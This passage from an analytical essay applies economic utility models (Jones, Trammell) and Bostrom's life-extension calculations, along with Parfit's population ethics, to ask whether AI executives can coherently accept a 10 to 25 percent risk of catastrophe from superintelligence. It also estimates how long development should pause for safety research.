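For trades between money and safety, a γ of 2 is probably too high, and 1.25 is a better guess. At that value, an average American can accept a 17 percent risk for 10 percent growth, which is more than Jones's headline results for γ = 2 and 3 would suggest. But if the executive counts only his own gains, even with a γ of 1.25 he can't accept a 10 percent risk unless AI makes him infinitely rich at once. To accept 25 percent coherently, he has to want abundance for other people or be one of the rare people for whom extra consumption hardly loses value as they get richer.

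All of these estimates come from modest changes in income, and nobody knows whether γ stays the same when people become 50 times richer. It is also unclear whether γ describes attitudes to extinction at all. In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of people, because each person has the same chance of dying in both cases. He notes that many people think extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the table shows.

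*The Economics of p(doom)* gives a limit of 0.28 percent for γ = 1.5, which looks incompatible with the 10 percent or more in the table. Most of the gap comes from the value placed on life. The paper's figures imply that a year of life is worth about 430 times a year's consumption, while Jones puts it at six times. Hardly anyone behaves as if life were worth 430 times consumption, so Jones's limits are the better guide.

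### Abundance for other people

An executive who cares about other people can accept a higher risk because they are poorer than he is. Their number alone doesn't raise the break-even risk, since a catastrophe would kill them too. At γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies a 14 percent risk for someone who consumes half the American average and 21 percent for someone who consumes a third of it. Most of the world's people consume less than a third. Jones told SIEPR that poorer countries might tolerate more AI risk for this reason.

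His formula can't measure how much more, because at γ = 2 it implies that anyone below about two-sevenths of American consumption values a year of life at less than what they consume in that year. This can't be right, since people have to be alive to consume anything. But the general point still holds, and an executive who mainly wants the world's poor to become rich can coherently accept a risk that would be absurd to accept for his own enrichment. Amodei at least describes success in these terms in his essays, which discuss what AI could do for poor countries.

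The gains have to reach the poor, though. If AI's owners kept most of the new wealth, success would mainly benefit people who have little use for more money, and the break-even risk would fall back toward the executive's own.

At γ = 2, an extra dollar does 10,000 times as much good for the average American as for a person who consumes 100 times more, and the ratio is higher still for the very poor. Someone who would risk extinction to enrich the poor should therefore be exceptionally keen on safer ways to do it, such as giving away most of his fortune. He can fairly reply that superintelligence might make billions of people rich and no private fortune could. But if he gives little away and resists taxes on what he has, concern for the poor is probably not what makes the gamble attractive to him.

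### Goods that nobody has invented yet

Jones's ceiling applies to a fixed range of goods. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would find that utility rises with the number of horses, but only toward a ceiling. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with an unlimited supply of horses and nothing else, so new kinds of goods must have raised the ceiling. Not every new product does this. For example, a double-sized loaf of bread gives people nothing they couldn't get from two ordinary loaves.

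The break-even risk is very sensitive to small rises in the ceiling. For the average American at γ = 2 with infinite consumption, it would go from 7 to 10 percent if AI's inventions raised the ceiling by 3 percent, from 7 to about 7.2, and it would reach 25 percent if they raised the ceiling by 24 percent. Even the rich executive could accept a 25 percent risk for his own sake if the ceiling rose by a third. He would have to care about pleasures that nobody can yet describe, but a person in 1500 could not have described recorded music either.

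Trammell and Jones have tried to measure whether past inventions did lift the ceiling. What people will pay to avoid a small chance of death depends on how good they expect the rest of their lives to be and on how much they would miss the money. Interest rates give an estimate of how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them over time. The growth rate of lifetime utility is then

$$g_{\text{utility}} = g_{\text{VSL}} + \rho - i$$

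where VSL, the value of a statistical life, is the amount people pay per death avoided, ρ is now pure time preference and i is the interest rate. By this method American lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations suggest that it roughly doubled.

The result is sensitive to the interest rate. If the right rate is four percentage points above the rate on Treasury bills, lifetime utility has fallen by more than half. In their baseline calculation, Trammell and Jones also find rapid gains up to 1980 and then a decline of about 0.5 percent a year through 2024, even though personal computers, the internet and smartphones arrived during the decline. In *Utility Growth and the VSL*, Trammell doubts that the recent figures are comparable with the older ones. He also allows that people may have become more averse to death for other reasons, such as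 no longer believing in Heaven.

New goods would also keep arriving without superintelligence, as all of those since 1940 did. They would make the status quo better and extinction a greater loss. To justify a large risk, AI would have to bring goods that people would otherwise get much later or never. Some of the most valuable would be medical, and their main benefit would be longer life rather than abundance.

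### Founders who tolerate risk

Jones has wondered whether the people building AI are less averse to risk. One of his slides for Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts the remark "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" next to the one-in-three result for log utility. *The Economics of p(doom)* similarly suggests that the public appearances and careers of AI chief executives indicate an exceptionally low aversion to existential risk, but neither work measures that aversion.

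If an executive's γ is close to 1, the table shows that he can accept a 24 percent risk for the sake of his own consumption alone, even at 100 times the average. That covers nearly all of the range Amodei and Musk have stated. So this explanation works in theory, but the evidence that founders have such a low γ is that they started companies. A founder whose company fails loses money and can usually try again. His willingness to take that risk is some evidence of how he values money, but weak evidence of how he would weigh money against everyone's death.

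Someone who claims to have log utility also has to accept some odd bargains. In Jones's model, such a person should accept any risk of extinction short of certainty in exchange for infinite consumption, which Jones finds unappealing. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, a planner with log utility who discounts the future at 3 percent a year should agree to certain extinction in 42 years if the economy grows at 30 percent a year until then. An executive who would refuse these bargains probably gets less from additional consumption than log utility implies, or values something besides consumption.

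A person can tolerate more risk either because their utility has low curvature or because they place little value on being alive. If the average American valued a year of life at only twice a year's consumption, the break-even risk at γ = 2 with infinite consumption would be 17 percent instead of 7. Such a low value on life would be hard to reconcile with an executive's heavy spending on doctors and bodyguards.

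### Paying to make the gamble safer

Even people who can accept a risk should want to reduce it. Jones has used the $10 million value of a life to estimate how much the United States should spend on reducing the risk from AI. By that standard, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's economic output per person. Spending that much makes sense only if it reduces the risk, so his model includes how much of the risk money can remove. He ran the model 10 million times, varying the risk of extinction between 0 and 2 percent along with other unknowns.

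The best level of spending averaged about 8 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. When the risk varied between 0 and 10 percent, the average rose to about 21 percent. These estimates leave out any value placed on future generations. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

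People who want abundance have especially little excuse for skimping on safety, because they would hardly miss the money in the future they hope for. Waiting can also be worthwhile for them. In Jones's second model, someone with log utility who expects 10 percent growth from AI can accept a 25 percent risk. If the economy grows at its usual 2 percent during a ten-year delay while researchers make AI safer, the delay is worth it to that person if it lowers the risk from 25 to 22 percent. At γ = 2, a ten-year delay is worth it if it lowers the risk from 5 to 3 percent, even with infinite consumption at the end of the wait. An executive who thinks a decade of research could lower the risk that much, but who builds now for the sake of abundance, is choosing the worse option by his own values.

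## Longer life as the reason

A person with these values builds advanced AI because it might save people alive today from dying of ageing and disease. Even for someone who is already rich, the wish for longer life can justify far more risk than the wish for wealth.

### Why longer life escapes the ceiling

Extra money adds little to the life of someone who already has plenty. An extra year adds a whole year of that life, and the better the life, the more the year is worth. Jones points out that longer life is also "in the same units" as the danger. In his simpler model, a person's chance of surviving T years is

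$$e^{-(\delta+m)T}$$

where δ is the yearly risk that AI kills everyone and m is the yearly risk of dying from anything else. Only the sum matters. If AI lowered m from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, people who cared only about staying alive could accept any δ below 0.5 percent, however rich they were.

Jones also adds longer life to his one-off gamble. He assumes that people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and that AI halves this chance, doubling life expectancy to 200. With 10 percent growth, the break-even risk rises from 4.9 to 29.0 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3. Infinite consumption raises these figures only to 30.4 and 26.9 percent.

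Most of the increase in break-even risk comes from longer life rather than greater wealth. Halving mortality lowers the model's discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, so a constant utility of u is worth u/0.02 without AI and u/0.015 with it. The break-even risk from longer life alone is therefore 1 − 0.015/0.02, or 25 percent. For the executive who consumes 100 times the average, halving mortality raises the break-even risk at γ = 2 from 0.05 to 25 percent, just enough to cover the top of Amodei's range. If AI reduced mortality by only a quarter, he could accept a risk of about 12.5 percent.

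More patient people can accept more risk, because the benefits of a longer life come late. In an example with no discounting, where the number of births stays constant and AI doubles everyone's lifespan, Jones finds that a planner should accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

### Bostrom's rule

Bostrom makes the most detailed case for accepting the risk for the sake of longer life. He counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

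His break-even risk of 97 percent comes from a simple choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. Someone who has the same probability m of dying every year can expect to live another 1/m years. Let m₀ be the yearly probability of dying without superintelligence and m₁ the probability after it succeeds, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. Never building gives people q₀/m₀ years, weighted by quality. Building now, with a probability x that everyone dies at once, gives them (1 − x)q₁/m₁. Building is better if

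$$(1-x)\frac{q_1}{m_1} > \frac{q_0}{m_0}, \quad\text{or}\quad x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, because world life expectancy is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. He sets m₁ at 1/1,400, which is roughly the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. People would still die in accidents, but their risk of death would no longer rise with age. He also tries a much smaller gain, from 40 remaining years to 60, in case ageing proves impossible to treat.

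| Remaining life expectancy | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 years becomes 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 40 years becomes 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

Even the smaller gain is enough to offset every risk that Amodei and Musk have stated. Offsetting a 10 percent risk takes only 4.4 extra years of life expectancy, and offsetting a 25 percent risk takes 13.3.

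The rule compares only life expectancies. Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he has said it would be highly misleading to read the model as showing that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. One reason is that the rule treats a 97 percent chance that everyone dies the same as a plan to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Most people would find that plan monstrous. He replies that his simple model ignores how the years are distributed, and that killing people deliberately may be worse than letting a technology go ahead, even when the life expectancies are equal. This is reasonable, but anyone who gives this reply accepts that life expectancy alone doesn't settle the matter. An executive who relies on the rule to accept a 25 percent risk needs to explain why he wouldn't kill a quarter of humanity to give everyone else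 very long lives.

### Impatience and the thousandth year

The 97 percent figure also assumes that a person cares as much about a year of life 1,000 years from now as about next year, which few people do. At a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, Bostrom's middle value, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now. This discounting makes the 1,400 years worth 33 present years and the 40 years without AI worth 18, so the break-even risk falls to 44 percent.

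Even 44 percent is probably too high, because the model assumes a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year. Under that assumption, many people would die very soon and a few would live past 150. A middle-aged person who can expect 40 more years is much more likely to live close to that long. Impatient people care most about the near future, so the lower chance of an early death makes the status quo path better for them. If the person lives exactly 40 more years, those years are worth 23 present years instead of 18, and the break-even risk falls to 28 percent.

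People may also value extra years less the more they already have. As Bostrom notes, few would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails. He models this with a curvature of 0.26, applied to years of life instead of consumption, which makes the value of a lifespan proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. Without discounting, 1,400 years would then be worth 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times.

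The next table adds these assumptions one at a time. Its figures come from putting Bostrom's values into his equations, first assuming his constant death rate and then assuming a person would otherwise live exactly 40 more years.

| Assumptions | Constant death rate | Exactly 40 more years |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 97% |
| 3% discount rate | 44% | 28% |
| Also diminishing value of years (γ = 0.26) | 35% | 22% |
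| Also life twice as good after success | 61% | 53% |

For a moderately impatient person, longer life alone justifies a risk of 20 to 30 percent, which is much closer to the stated risks than to 97 percent. Impatience affects the acceptable risk more than any other factor. If all years are of equal quality and extra years don't have diminishing value, a person who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years can accept a 53 percent risk at a discount rate of 1.5 percent, but only a 12 percent risk at a rate of 5 percent.

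The curvature matters less than one might expect. Studies in health economics usually put the power between 0.65 and 0.85. If a person doesn't discount the future, the power would have to fall below 0.08 before a 25 percent risk became too high. But nobody has lived for 1,000 years, so these studies can only measure how people value lifespans of ordinary length.

Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little. On this view, most of the 1,400 years are worthless, and only a better quality of life could justify much risk. Bostrom suspects that the view confuses old age with the illness, loneliness and pain that usually come with it. Even with those burdens, old people seem to value their time highly. In a study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining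 year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still want to live at 80, but weaker evidence about what they would want at 800.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that most people don't think about their lives this way. He expects that the average person, if asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would reject even 1 percent and find the question bizarre. This guess is plausible, though people might answer differently after considering that they will die anyway. An executive who accepts the gamble on behalf of people now alive needs the guess to be wrong. Replying to similar complaints in comments on the web version of his paper, Bostrom agrees that people have preferences his models leave out. He says he wouldn't, all things considered, endorse the narrow view he analyzes, but thinks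 it may be part of a more plausible one.

### How long to wait

A person who wants longer life can also wait for the risk to fall. The longer they wait, the more people die of ordinary causes before the launch. Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk by a fixed fraction g each year, so that an initial risk of p₀ becomes p₀e^(−rt) after t years, where r = −ln(1 − g). Life expectancy is then highest if the launch comes at

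$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now. This means people should wait only until the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, this threshold is 19 percent, so someone facing a 10 percent risk should launch at once and someone facing 25 percent should wait 2.8 years. If research halves the risk each year, the threshold is 3.4 percent and the person facing 25 percent should wait 2.9 years. If research removes only a hundredth of the risk each year, that person should launch at once because waiting reduces the risk too slowly.

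Making success even better hardly changes these answers. With research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the threshold would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent if people could live forever after a successful launch.

Bostrom then adds the same complications as before. His results for an initial risk of 20 percent are typical. Each column keeps the assumptions of the columns to its left.

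| Risk removed each year | Life-years only | 3% discount rate | Life twice as good after success | Diminishing value (γ = 0.26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 4 days |
| 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

Discounting the future lengthens the wait because the centuries that success would add count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. A better quality of life after success shortens the wait, because people spend each year of delay in worse conditions. If life after success would be good enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry. Diminishing value from extra years of life makes people more cautious, since they gain less from the later centuries.

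Launching on the best date also matters less than it appears from the table. One reader of Bostrom's paper reran the life-years model for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year. Launching after eight months gives people a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Waiting 11 years reduces this by only a tenth, to about 1,008 years, and reduces the risk at launch from 19 to 6 percent. Someone who cares even slightly about anything besides the life-years of people now alive, such as whether humanity survives, could easily prefer the longer wait.

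### Fast development and a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have a finished but unreleased system, because they can test that system and use it to help with the research. He assumes that they then cut the risk at a yearly rate of 70 percent for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the following year, 5 or 10 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent from then on.

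If the finished system existed today with a risk of 20 percent, the best pause would be 1.3 years, the length of the two fast stages combined, and would lower the risk to about 10 percent. The same pause would lower an initial risk of 25 percent to about 13 percent. After that, research lowers the risk too slowly to make up for the people who die while it continues.

If the system is still years away, people now alive may gain from reaching it sooner. Bostrom sums up his advice to build it quickly and then pause as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, building it would normally take five years, and research during that time would remove only 5 percent of the risk each year. If the initial risk is 20 percent, developers should skip the five years if they can and then pause for 1.3 years.

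The advice depends on rates of progress that Bostrom assumed and nobody has measured. It also assumes that hurrying doesn't make the final research less productive, but a company that rushed might finish the system without the tools or people needed to study it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* attaches similar conditions to a late pause.

A developer might also hope that tests will show when to stop waiting. In Bostrom's model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its true risk. The tests usually expose a very dangerous system, but they can't reliably tell a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, so they help little over most of the range that Amodei and Musk have given. Adding the tests makes the average launch later in four of his eight scenarios and earlier in the other four.

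This model offers a way to check an executive's sincerity. If he is rushing to build superintelligence for the sake of people now alive, he should also be preparing to hold back the finished product for a year or so, when releasing it would be most profitable.

### What a year of waiting has to achieve

If the stated risk is 25 percent, how much would a year of research have to reduce it for the wait to benefit people now alive?

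For someone who expects success to bring 1,400 years of life, the status quo path is worth almost nothing by comparison. The extra year of ordinary life that people get by waiting is therefore too small to matter. The cost of waiting is that a fraction d of people die during the year and miss the benefits, so S′ is (1 − d)S. Waiting is better if

$$(1-p')(1-d) > 1-p$$

With Bostrom's death rate of 1/40, d is about 2.5 percent. The chance of success has to rise from 75 percent to more than 0.75/0.975, or 76.9 percent, so the risk has to fall by about 1.9 percentage points, to below 23.1 percent.

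The result changes if the calculation uses the number of people who actually die. Bostrom puts this at 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The chance of success then has to rise only from 75 percent to 75.6 percent (0.75/0.9925), so reducing the risk by 0.6 percentage points is enough.

Bostrom's model uses a constant death rate of 1/40 a year, which gives the right average lifespan but more than three times as many deaths in the first year as actually occur. Real death rates are low for most of life and climb steeply in old age, so the model exaggerates what people lose from a short wait.

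The error can reverse the model's result. Suppose the stated risk is 10 percent and a year of research would lower it to 9. The constant rate implies that people should launch now, since the year would have to remove 2.3 points to be worthwhile. But given the actual number of deaths, removing 0.7 points is enough, so they should wait. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, replacing the constant rate with today's death rate lowers the threshold for launching from 19 percent to about 6 percent. The threshold would rise a little during a long wait, as the people now alive grew older. Someone facing a 25 percent risk should then wait roughly a decade instead of 2.8 years.

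### Whether AI would extend life soon

All of this holds only if a successful superintelligence would make people live much longer, and it might not. Ageing could be harder to solve than other problems, or only the rich might be able to afford treatment.

If all years of life count equally, much longer lives can justify a large risk of catastrophe even if they are unlikely or go to few people. A 1 percent chance that success brings 1,400-year lives, with no gain otherwise, would justify a 25 percent risk of killing everyone. So would a guarantee that success gives one person in 100 such a life and nobody else any gain. Hardly anyone would accept either bargain, which suggests that hardly anyone counts all years equally.

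With a 3 percent discount rate, the argument needs much firmer evidence that superintelligence would lengthen life. An executive who would otherwise live exactly 40 more years should accept a 25 percent risk for the sake of longer life only if the chance that successful superintelligence brings 1,400-year lives is at least 84 percent. For a 10 percent risk, that chance must be at least 28 percent.

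Bostrom's models also assume that death rates fall as soon as the launch succeeds. Yet he argues that AI slightly weaker than superintelligence wouldn't reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of patients. A superintelligence would face some of the same delays. It might shorten the trials by predicting their results, but it couldn't observe the effect of a drug over 20 years without waiting 20 years. Amodei's vision is somewhat slower. Häggström describes Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as centering on AI fitting a century of scientific progress into a decade.

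A ten-year delay would matter little to someone who was going to live another 40 years, but at today's rate more than 600 million people would die during it and lose any chance of a longer life. The very old and the gravely ill are the least likely to live long enough to benefit, and they also have the strongest reason to hurry.

### Life extension without superintelligence

If ordinary medicine could greatly extend life, the status quo path would be much better and the gamble much less attractive. Several readers of Bostrom's paper made this objection. One complained that he had modeled the progress of safety research in great detail but never estimated the chance that biotechnology would extend life within the next 20 to 40 years.

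He suggests that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 percent within five years, they might do best to wait 50 years for superintelligence. Most of them would still be alive by then, and their chance of dying during the wait would be lower than their chance of dying over ten years at present death rates. When he instead supposes that ordinary death rates fall to 1/1,400 once a finished system exists, the best pause for a 20 percent risk lengthens less. In one scenario it goes from 1.3 years to 3.3, or to 6.3 if the discount rate is 1.5 percent.

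Ordinary medicine could undermine the case for ever building superintelligence if it were likely enough to bring 1,400-year lives to people now alive. If all years count equally, a 25 percent risk is worth taking unless the chance of such a breakthrough is at least 74 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate and exactly 40 years left, a 12 percent chance is enough to make the 25 percent risk too high, while a 10 percent risk becomes too high only at a 65 percent chance. Someone who counts all years equally can therefore ignore slower medicine when deciding whether to build at all, but someone who discounts later years and accepts a 25 percent risk can't.

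Another reader proposed cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that later technology can revive them. If it works, people who die while waiting for superintelligence may still have a chance at a long life. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but notes that almost nobody uses them. He agrees that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He says technical progress in longevity medicine has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

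A company could build AI that designs drugs and predicts their side effects without building a system that might take over the world. If such tools could extend life by even a few decades, people would have much more time to make superintelligence safe. An executive who wants longer life above all should therefore be investing heavily in these tools. If he believes that only superintelligence can solve ageing, he would need evidence, because that is a claim about biology.

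### The builder's own age

For an executive who cares only about his own lifespan, age makes little difference to whether he should want superintelligence at all. If he counts all years equally, his break-even risk is 96 percent with 60 years left to live and 99 percent with 10.

How long someone who wants AI to extend his life should wait depends heavily on his age. A healthy man in his forties might have a 0.2 percent chance of dying in the next year. If the risk of catastrophe is 25 percent, he should wait another year as long as research lowers that risk by more than 0.15 percentage points. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, he should keep waiting for well over a decade. An older executive with a 5 percent chance of dying within the year should wait only if research lowers the risk by about 4 points. He should be willing to launch much sooner, unless he cares more about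 his grandchildren than about living to see the launch himself.

Fear of his own death gives a healthy, middle-aged executive a reason to want superintelligence in his lifetime, but almost no reason to want it this year. If he is in a hurry for the sake of longer life, he must be thinking mainly of other people, such as a dying parent or the millions who will die next year. He also has to believe that a year of safety research would barely reduce the risk. If the risk is 25 percent, the 62 million deaths during that year justify refusing to wait only if the research would lower the risk by less than 0.6 percentage points.

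## Low concern for future generations

Bostrom calculates the break-even risks for longer life by counting only people who are alive now. If later generations count too, a catastrophe destroys far more, and an executive who accepts a 25 percent risk for the sake of the living has to explain why the larger loss doesn't change his decision. He may give later generations little weight or expect there to be few people in them.

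### Four ways to see less in the future

People often confuse four positions that make extinction seem less bad. The simplest is not caring about future generations. Someone who holds it would bury nuclear waste where it will poison people in 300 years rather than pay anything extra for a safer site.

Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit only because it comes later. It reduces the weight a person gives the distant future, but not to zero. If every year is equally good and a person discounts at 3 percent a year, everything more than a century away makes up 5 percent of the future's total value. At 1 percent it makes up 37 percent, and at 0.1 percent it makes up 90 percent.

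On the person-affecting view, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favor making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Someone who agrees may care a great deal about how a child's life goes if the child will exist, but see no loss if nobody conceives the child. Bostrom uses a narrower version, in which only people who already exist count. The opposing impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may never exist.

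The last position, doubt that the future will be long or good, is a belief rather than a value. A person who thinks all lives matter equally may still expect a nuclear war to end humanity within a few centuries, or expect most later lives to be miserable, and so think an AI catastrophe would destroy less of value.

These positions can matter a lot. In an earlier example, success raises the value of life for people now living from 1 to 2, and the total for everyone born later from 99 to 100.

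| Position | Weight on later people | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone counts equally | 1 | 2% |
| Not caring about posterity | 0 | 50% |
| Pure time preference, strong enough to cut later value by nine-tenths | 0.1 | 9% |
| Person-affecting view, counting only people now alive | 0 | 50% |
| Doubt: a one in ten chance that later generations would exist anyway | 0.1 | 9% |

In this example, a person can accept a 10 percent risk only if they give later people a weight of 0.09 or less, and a 25 percent risk only if the weight is about 0.02 or less.

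Pure time preference is an awkward justification for someone who would accept the risk to live longer, because it also discounts the extra centuries they hope to live. It is more useful to someone who wants abundance. By Jones's formula, with γ at 2, infinite consumption justifies a 7 percent risk for an average American who discounts at 2 percent a year and a 10 percent risk for one who discounts at 5 percent. The justified risk never exceeds 14 percent, however high the discount rate.

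### Whether a later life matters less

Pure time preference is also the hardest of these attitudes to defend as a moral view. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, considers six arguments for discounting the welfare of future people and rejects them all. At a rate of 5 percent, one death next year would outweigh about 300 million deaths in 400 years' time. (Parfit puts it at more than a billion, which takes a slightly higher rate.)

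Several of the arguments for discounting the future rely on factors that only tend to correlate with distance in time. Predictions about the far future are more often wrong, later people may be richer, and money invested today can grow. Parfit answers that we should account for the uncertainty, the wealth or the investment returns directly. Nobody proposes caring less about the effects of our actions with each yard of distance, although distance in space also correlates with many morally important things.

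Another argument is that people owe more to their own children than to strangers. Parfit agrees, but thinks this extra concern should fade over later generations to a level above zero, since we also owe something to strangers. He also thinks it does not justify causing grave harm. If a government expected fallout from a nuclear test to kill several people, it could not justify the test by moving it to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners died instead.

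The argument for a discount rate that is closest to an AI executive's situation is that, without one, the present generation might have to make unlimited sacrifices. He could say that people alive today shouldn't have to die of ageing to make later generations a little safer. Parfit allows that there may be a limit to what one generation owes another. But such a limit is no reason to think that later lives matter less, and it doesn't justify ignoring them when protecting them requires little sacrifice.

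### Many deaths and extinction

Parfit asks his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believes most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99 percent, but he thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilization is only a few thousand years old, so if its whole possible history were a day, less than a second would have passed. If 1 percent of people survived, they and their descendants could still live out the rest of that history.

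Parfit notes that someone who sees little value in the sum of happiness might still reach the same conclusion from this comparison by valuing science, art and progress toward a just world, since the greatest achievements are probably still to come. This is a problem for an executive who says he is building AI to advance science, because he may have a great deal to lose after his own lifetime even if he is neutral about making happy people.

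*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, roughly supports Parfit's claim about most people. Respondents did not generally think extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe from which humanity could recover. More of them did when extinction meant losing a utopian future, so anyone who expects superintelligence to bring such a future should find extinction especially bad.

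Jones's models treat a 10 percent chance of extinction like the death of 10 percent of people. But the two differ if later generations count and hold 99 of the 100 units of value, as in the example above. The death of a tenth of the people now alive would then be a loss of 0.1 units, while a 10 percent chance of extinction would be an expected loss of 10 units, which is a hundred times worse.

Bostrom once took the impersonal view much further. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", he considered how many people could live if humanity spread to other galaxies, and how much would be lost by getting there later. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades would lose only a tiny share of those lives. He estimated that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million years is 1 percent of a billion.

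Someone who values future generations highly can almost never accept a 10 to 25 percent risk if waiting would lower it. The main reason not to wait indefinitely is that something else might destroy humanity first. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder in which the best time to launch is when another year of research would improve the odds of success by no more than other dangers would reduce the odds of surviving that year. Suppose research removes a tenth of the AI risk each year and other dangers carry a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction. Someone facing a 25 percent risk should then wait 31 years, until the risk is below 1 percent. Someone who counts only people now living should wait roughly a decade.

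High concern for the future is still compatible with eventually building superintelligence, even at great risk, if humanity could reach other galaxies only with its help, but the impersonal view rules out hurrying to build it.

### Two opposite results from patience

Jones also tried giving the future more weight in his model of a one-off gamble on infinite consumption. If AI does not lengthen lives, this reduces the risk people will accept. At γ = 2, lowering the discount rate from 2 to 0.55 percent lowers the break-even risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent, and the break-even risk approaches zero as the discount rate does.

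Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling on utility even without AI, so AI only gets them there sooner. On a scale where the average American now has a utility of 6 a year, getting there sooner is worth 25 at a discount rate of 2 percent and 39 at 0.55 percent, and it can never be worth more than 50. A catastrophe would destroy the whole future with AI, which is worth 350 at 2 percent and about 1,270 at 0.55 percent. That value grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

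If AI also halves the death rate, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, giving the future more weight raises the break-even risk from 30.4 to 91.2 percent at γ = 2 and from 26.9 to 91.0 percent at γ = 3. Halving mortality still takes half a percentage point off the model's discount rate, but with the added weight the rate falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent, which makes a constant utility worth 11 times as much. Longer life alone therefore justifies a risk of up to 1 − 1/11, or about 91 percent.

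A figure as high as 91 percent depends on Jones's discount rate, which he set just above the point where a future with AI becomes infinitely valuable while a future without it does not. It also depends on his assumption that the birth rate stays constant. Fewer deaths then make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever, so after 1,000 years a world with AI has about 150 times as many people as a world without it. Most of the gain that justifies a 91 percent risk comes from these additional people, who count for nothing on a person-affecting view.

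Jones says the constant birth rate is not important, and points to his example with a fixed number of births, where the highest acceptable risk is still 50 percent. But the drop from 91 to 50 percent suggests that the birth rate matters a lot. Both figures assume that the alternative is never having AI. For the planner who accepts 91 percent, delaying AI by a year would be worthwhile if it lowered a 25 percent risk by about 0.4 percentage points.

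### The argument for counting only the living

The person-affecting case for accepting the risk has five steps.

1. One outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody.
2. Never existing is not worse for the people who never exist.
3. The absence of later generations therefore does not make extinction worse, and only the loss to people alive at the time remains.
4. Those people will die anyway on the status quo path, and superintelligence could give them much longer or better lives.
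5. Building it is therefore justified if it improves the prospects of people now alive.

Step 4 is about facts. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the first two steps.

The trouble with step 1 is that our choices affect who will exist. As Parfit (1984) argues in *The Non-Identity Problem*, a chapter of the same book, none of us would have existed if our parents had conceived at a different time. Any large policy changes whom people meet and when they have children, so within a few generations it leads to an entirely different population. Suppose a country chooses a risky energy policy that kills many people centuries later. Those people would never have existed under a safer policy. If their lives were worth living, the risky policy was worse for no one, so by step 1 there was nothing bad about it.

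AI could change who is born at least as thoroughly as an energy policy could. If it led to a permanent dictatorship, everyone born after the first few generations would exist only because of it, and under step 1 their oppression would not count as long as their lives were worth living. Futures like this may well be part of what Amodei means by things going "really, really badly".

In a later talk, Parfit called his own position the No-Difference View, which holds that such effects are just as bad even though they are worse for no one. He had hoped everyone would accept it, but not everyone has. A defender of the person-affecting view can instead weaken step 1 by saying that perhaps we should make life as good as possible for whoever comes later, without a duty to ensure that anyone does. The dictatorship would still be wrong on this view, but the absence of later generations would be no loss.

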